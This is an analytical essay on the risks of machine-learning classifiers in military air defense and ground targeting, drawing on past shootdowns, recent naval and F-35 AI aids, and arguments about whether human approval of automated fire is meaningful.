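Trials alone are a slow way to show that a classifier is safe. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n, because a classifier with that error rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. In Iraq, Patriot shot down roughly 1 friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To show that a classifier's error rate is lower than that, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake, which is more than the 41,000 sorties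 the whole coalition flew in the war. The same arithmetic applies to written rules, but testers can read those and aim their trials at the dangerous cases. Simulated flights can supply the missing trials, but only for situations the simulation's designers thought to include.

Retraining a classifier can change many of its parameters at once, so an update that teaches it to recognize a new missile may also make it misidentify a friendly jet that it used to identify correctly. The Pentagon's requirement that engineers recheck safety features after changing the software therefore matters more for a trained classifier and takes longer to meet.

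Patriot's written rules also failed in unusual situations because, as Hawley put it, such algorithms "operate in a black-and-white world". A classifier can give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but they mean little for an object unlike anything in its training data.

One remedy is a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes such a check for an earlier step, detecting that a target is present. Conventional radar detectors assume a statistical model of the background echoes from sea and land, and their false alarm rate becomes unsteady when the real background differs from that model. The proposed detector learns the background from radar data that contains no targets, and flags any echo that does not fit. A similar check could warn an operator that the classifier was not trained on tracks like this one. But an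 unfamiliar track may also be a damaged jet or an ally's new aircraft, so the crew should treat the warning as a reason to look for other evidence, not as a sign of hostility.

Some mistakes would remain however much training data engineers collected. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) tested a system that sorts aerial targets into eight types by features such as velocity, acceleration, height and the strength of the radar echo. The system did poorly on bombers and airliners because they move alike and return similar echoes. To tell them apart, a crew needs a different kind of evidence, such as a transponder reply or a flight plan.

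Trained classifiers also make it harder to tell an operator why the system flagged a track. Rule-based software can list the conditions the track met. For a classifier, engineers can estimate how much each measurement influenced the answer, but *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that many such models remain largely black boxes. The tutorial is about computer networks. Security staff in that field start ignoring even correct alerts when they get too many.

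But written rules do not help a crew that cannot see them. To the soldiers who shot down the Tornado, the basis for the missile label was about as opaque as it would have been if a neural network had produced it.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people looking for cyberattacks on drones, offers a useful way to test for this. Its classifier was right about 81 percent of the time, and the researchers included cases where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, so that participants could not rely on the confidence figure alone. Air defense trials should include such cases too, because a crew that has only seen confident answers turn out right has had no practice in doubting them.

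### AI aids for air defense

The Royal Navy first used AI at sea against missiles in May 2021, during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, crews on the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster used two programs, Startle and Sycoiea, against a supersonic missile threat. Scott (2021), writing for the defense publisher Janes, reports that Startle, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators alerts and recommendations, while Sycoiea, made by CGI, evaluates threats to the ship and the wider force and assigns weapons to them.

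The government claimed that the software improved early detection. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) describes an exercise in detecting, tracking and defeating incoming missiles, including some that skim the sea at twice the speed of sound. The exercise was a demanding test of whether the software helps a crew notice an attack, but a weaker test of whether it would avoid flagging an airliner as a threat, because the crews knew that missiles were coming. Threat evaluation also differs from identification, so somebody would still have to recognise a friendly jet.

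It is unclear whether either program went into regular service. ASDNews' *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (2025) reports a later project to upgrade British warships' combat management system, which already evaluates threats and assigns weapons, but does not establish that Startle or Sycoiea is part of that project.

Iris, a more recent American aid made by the software company Rebellion, addresses the problem that Vincennes faced. It works on top of a ship's existing systems and helps sailors spot and track targets, predict what they will do, and assign weapons. For example, it can estimate whether an object is more likely an airliner or an armed enemy drone. Defense One (2025) reported that the US Navy had extended the contract by 14 months to put Iris on two ships, with sea tests planned for 2026. The company was asking sailors for advice on adapting it to Aegis.

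Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, is also adding machine learning to it. The company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims that Aegis "continually gets better" at detecting drones and advanced cruise missiles, and that automated testing has shortened a months-long process to days or even hours. Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin advances AI-enabled Aegis system to counter drone threats* repeats the company's claim that the system learns from operations in real time and separates real threats from false signals.

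The claims about learning and testing are hard to reconcile if the software changes during a mission. Testers can approve a particular version before it goes to sea, but if it keeps learning afterwards, the crew will be using a version the testers never approved. If "real time" only means that engineers ashore retrain the software quickly and test it before sending it out, the problem is smaller. In either case, the new training data needs correct labels. If a crew wrongly records a friendly jet as a missile and nobody corrects the record, the next version will be trained on the error.

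The same company flight-tested AI identification on the F-35 fighter in a project called Overwatch. Zawya's *Lockheed Martin applying AI to enhance F-35 combat identification system*, a company press release from early 2026, says that engineers labelled a new type of radio emitter, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. TWZ's *AI is now helping the F-35 spot enemy air defenses* explains that the software identifies emitters such as the radars of air defense batteries, so it does not show a pilot whether another aircraft is friendly. It might have helped the F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar in 2003, but only if he mistook the radar for an Iraqi one.

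| Aid | Function | Latest known stage | Who makes the performance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | Alerts about the air picture | Trial at sea, 2021 | UK government |
| Sycoiea | Threat evaluation and weapon assignment | Trial at sea, 2021 | UK government |
| Iris | Identifying and prioritising targets | Ship tests planned for 2026 | Rebellion |
| Machine learning in Aegis | Detection, tracking and choice of weapon | In development, with some updates sent to ships | Lockheed Martin |
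| Project Overwatch | Identifying radio emitters | Flight test, reported in February 2026 | Lockheed Martin |

No independent evaluation of these aids appears to be public, nor does any count of how often they mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat. The academic classifier has not been used at sea, but its developers reported that it confused bombers with airliners. Another reason for caution is that engineers lack good training data on the aircraft they most want to recognise, because countries hide what their aircraft can do (Semafor, *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time*, 2026).

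The Pentagon wants more software of this kind. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a September 2026 request for a program that would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports and display the results within five seconds, preferably two. The program would issue alerts with confidence scores, and the same alerts could go to an analyst who decides, a person who only supervises, or an automated process. According to the request, existing tools have difficulty distinguishing objects that are close together and keeping their models of threats current.

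A confidence score is useful only if about 90 of every 100 tracks that score 90 percent are threats. Engineers can check this in trials, but a score that was accurate when most tracks were missiles will be too high when most are friendly jets. An automated process will act on any score above its threshold, even a doubtful one that an analyst could question.

### When approval is only nominal

Hawley noticed that promoters of newer automation tended to dismiss experience with older systems as irrelevant. He agreed that the technology was improving but thought that preparing people to supervise it was the harder problem. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, their 2021 study of 28 air defense systems and several shootdowns, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts go further and argue that a person's approval can become nominal while the procedures still require it. As designers gave the computer more tasks,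 operators went from controlling the system to watching it, and their remaining job became very small but impossibly complex.

They also argue that armed forces came to accept this without deciding to. Each upgrade reduced the operator's role a little more, and after decades of use the result seemed normal. Diplomats who debate human control over future weapons may therefore be negotiating a standard that existing systems have already weakened.

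Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system makes decisions and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. The conditions failed in different ways in two of the shootdowns.

| Condition | Tornado, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
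|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | The crew did not know how broad the missile criteria were | The new watch team did not know that IFF was failing |
| Understanding the situation | The crew had no shared air picture | The crew believed that the jets had landed |
| Ability to scrutinise | About a minute, with no second source within reach | Enough time and information, according to investigators |

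The argument fits the Tornado case very well, since all three conditions failed. It fits the Gettysburg case less well, because the computer had not chosen the target and there was time to ask questions. Approval could have been a real check in that case if the crew had known what to doubt.

Supporters of automatic defense reply that people exercise control earlier, when they set the criteria and choose the mode. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use to be decisive. But a ship's crew may have only 43 seconds to decide on the first shot at a sea-skimming missile, and may face several missiles at once. Bode and Watts want international law to make their conditions hard limits. Applied strictly, those limits would seem to rule out the automatic modes that ships keep for such attacks, and crews would die as a result.

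The study also acknowledges limits in its evidence. It relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and could not establish the rules armed forces follow when using each system. Because it examined shootdowns, which are by definition failures of control, it can show that human approval is sometimes meaningless but not how often. It is more persuasive as a warning against counting every human approval as a safeguard than as a case against all automatic fire.

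### Would better identification have saved Flight 655?

The loss of Flight 655 is the best historical argument for AI aids. Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft at a modest speed, inside an airway and with only a Mode 3 code. An aid that combined these facts with the flight schedule would probably have rated an airliner as a serious possibility. It would have kept using the earlier altitudes, which a busy operator might forget, and still included a delayed flight among the possible matches.

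The aid would not have needed to be certain. In the firing threshold F / (F + M), take F, the harm from a mistaken shot, as the 290 people on the airliner, and M, the harm from a missed attacker, as the 37 sailors killed on Stark. The target must then be at least 290 / 327, or about 89 percent, likely to be hostile. If the aid had shown even a 15 percent chance of an airliner, and the captain had believed it, he should have held his fire. (An attack that killed as many people as were on the airliner would lower the threshold to 50 percent, and the aid would have had to be much surer.)

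But the correct height was already on a console in front of the captain's adviser, who did not look at it. The crew could have overlooked a probability on another screen too. They would have been more likely to notice an alert that interrupted them, provided it did not also go off for every other aircraft that morning. Admiral Crowe also thought the captain would have fired even on a climbing aircraft. If engineers had trained the aid on US ships' records, in which every track from Iran was initially assumed to be an enemy, it might have reproduced that assumption.

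A classifier could have worked well despite the misaligned Iranian display in 2020, since the airliner's speed and climb were still correct. Better identification would have helped less in some other cases. On Gettysburg, an aid that used the ship's own IFF and data link would have received the same faulty information as the crew, and could have made matters worse by changing "unknown" to "probably a missile".

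### What the operator can check

AI aids can therefore add their own errors, and whether those errors kill anyone depends heavily on what other information the operator can see. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 friendly aircraft as hostile, and an operator must approve each shot. The numbers are illustrative and assume that every approved shot destroys its target.

| | Operator with independent evidence | Operator who sees only the machine's output |
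|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft wrongly flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Flags the operator rejects | 9 | 1 |
| Friendly aircraft lost | 1 | 9 |

Both operators work under the same approval rule, and someone could truthfully report of either system that a human approved every engagement. To reduce the losses to one without giving the second operator better evidence, engineers would have to cut the classifier's wrong flags ninefold, from 10 to about 1.1.

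A better classifier can increase losses if it makes people check less. Suppose engineers halve the wrong flags to 5, and the operator with independent evidence grows so used to correct answers that he rejects only half of the wrong ones. He then loses 2.5 aircraft on average, up from 1. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect an effect in this direction, though not of this size.

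The evidence must also arrive in time. If it reaches the operator before he has to decide in a share q of cases, and he otherwise has only the machine's output, the expected losses are

9q′ + q, where q′ = 1 − q

which simplifies to 9 − 8q. Evidence that arrives in time in half the cases leaves 5 losses. A battery that has to relay a question by radio, as the Tornado battery did, may get its answer in time in very few cases.

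Evidence is an independent check on a classifier only if it can be right when the classifier is wrong. An unanswered IFF query is no check on a classifier that has already used the missing reply, and a second classifier trained on the same data will tend to make the same mistakes. A count of jets still in the air, a call to the pilot or a report from another aircraft that can see the target is much better. This caution also puts crews at risk, because operators with conflicting evidence will wrongly reject some real missiles. The table leaves out real missiles, so an armed force would need to measure those errors too before deciding how much checking to require.

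Supporters of AI reply that any safeguard can fail, and that an AI aid can be the independent check. For example, a program that studies camera images might recognise an airliner that the radar software had labelled a missile. That is a good use of AI, but it depends on keeping the two programs separate and showing the crew when they disagree. If engineers merge the two results into a single score, the crew can't see the disagreement, which may be the only sign that something is wrong.

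### Targets on the ground

Armed forces also use AI to find targets on the ground. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes US Army software that helps soldiers spot hidden or camouflaged targets from drones. The software is trained on images of relevant targets. The Army has tried it with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, already use computer vision to recognise targets, usually with human approval.

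The lessons about unfamiliar inputs and independent evidence apply directly to AI that identifies targets. A classifier that has never seen a type of farm vehicle may mistake it for a rocket launcher, and an analyst who looks only at the same image may make the same mistake. People may also fail to pass on what they know. Someone in another office may know that a building is a clinic, much as the carrier's crew could have known which jets were in the air.

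Time pressure is a much weaker excuse for misidentifying targets on the ground than in air defense, because an army choosing its own targets can mostly set its own pace, while an air defense crew must react before a missile arrives. In Dagens' *US Army says it is "drowning in data", forcing shift to AI*, Colonel Jeff Pickler expects that the US Army might have to process more than 1,500 targets a day in a European war. One analyst working around the clock would have less than 58 seconds for each, about as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado had. With ten analysts on duty at all times, each target would get nearly ten minutes, and commanders could also attack fewer targets. Troops already under fire are an exception, since they may have only seconds.

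The Army wants the AI and its analysts in that program to agree on as much as 90 to 95 percent of targets. High agreement could mean that the software has become accurate, or that the analysts have stopped questioning it. In the calculation, the operator who saw only the machine's output agreed with 9 of its 10 wrong flags. The Army would learn more by having analysts judge some targets before they see the AI's answer, then checking both answers against what was really there.

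Several protections for aircraft have no good equivalent for civilians on the ground, who do not carry transponders, file plans for most journeys or keep to set corridors. Lists of protected sites can cover hospitals and schools, but not a family in a car. Identity is also less clear on the ground. An object in the sky is an airliner or a missile whatever anyone aboard intends, but a man with a truck may be a fighter or a farmer, and a picture of the truck may not show which. The error rate of a good air defense system would therefore be a poor guide to how a similar classifier would perform over a town.

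Mistakes in the air are also easier to discover. When a jet fails to return, its own side starts looking for the reason within minutes, and investigators of these shootdowns had recordings, wreckage or surviving crews to help them. After a strike on the wrong truck, the attacker may not know that anything went wrong. The strike then stays in the records as a success, and engineers may use it to train the next version of the classifier.
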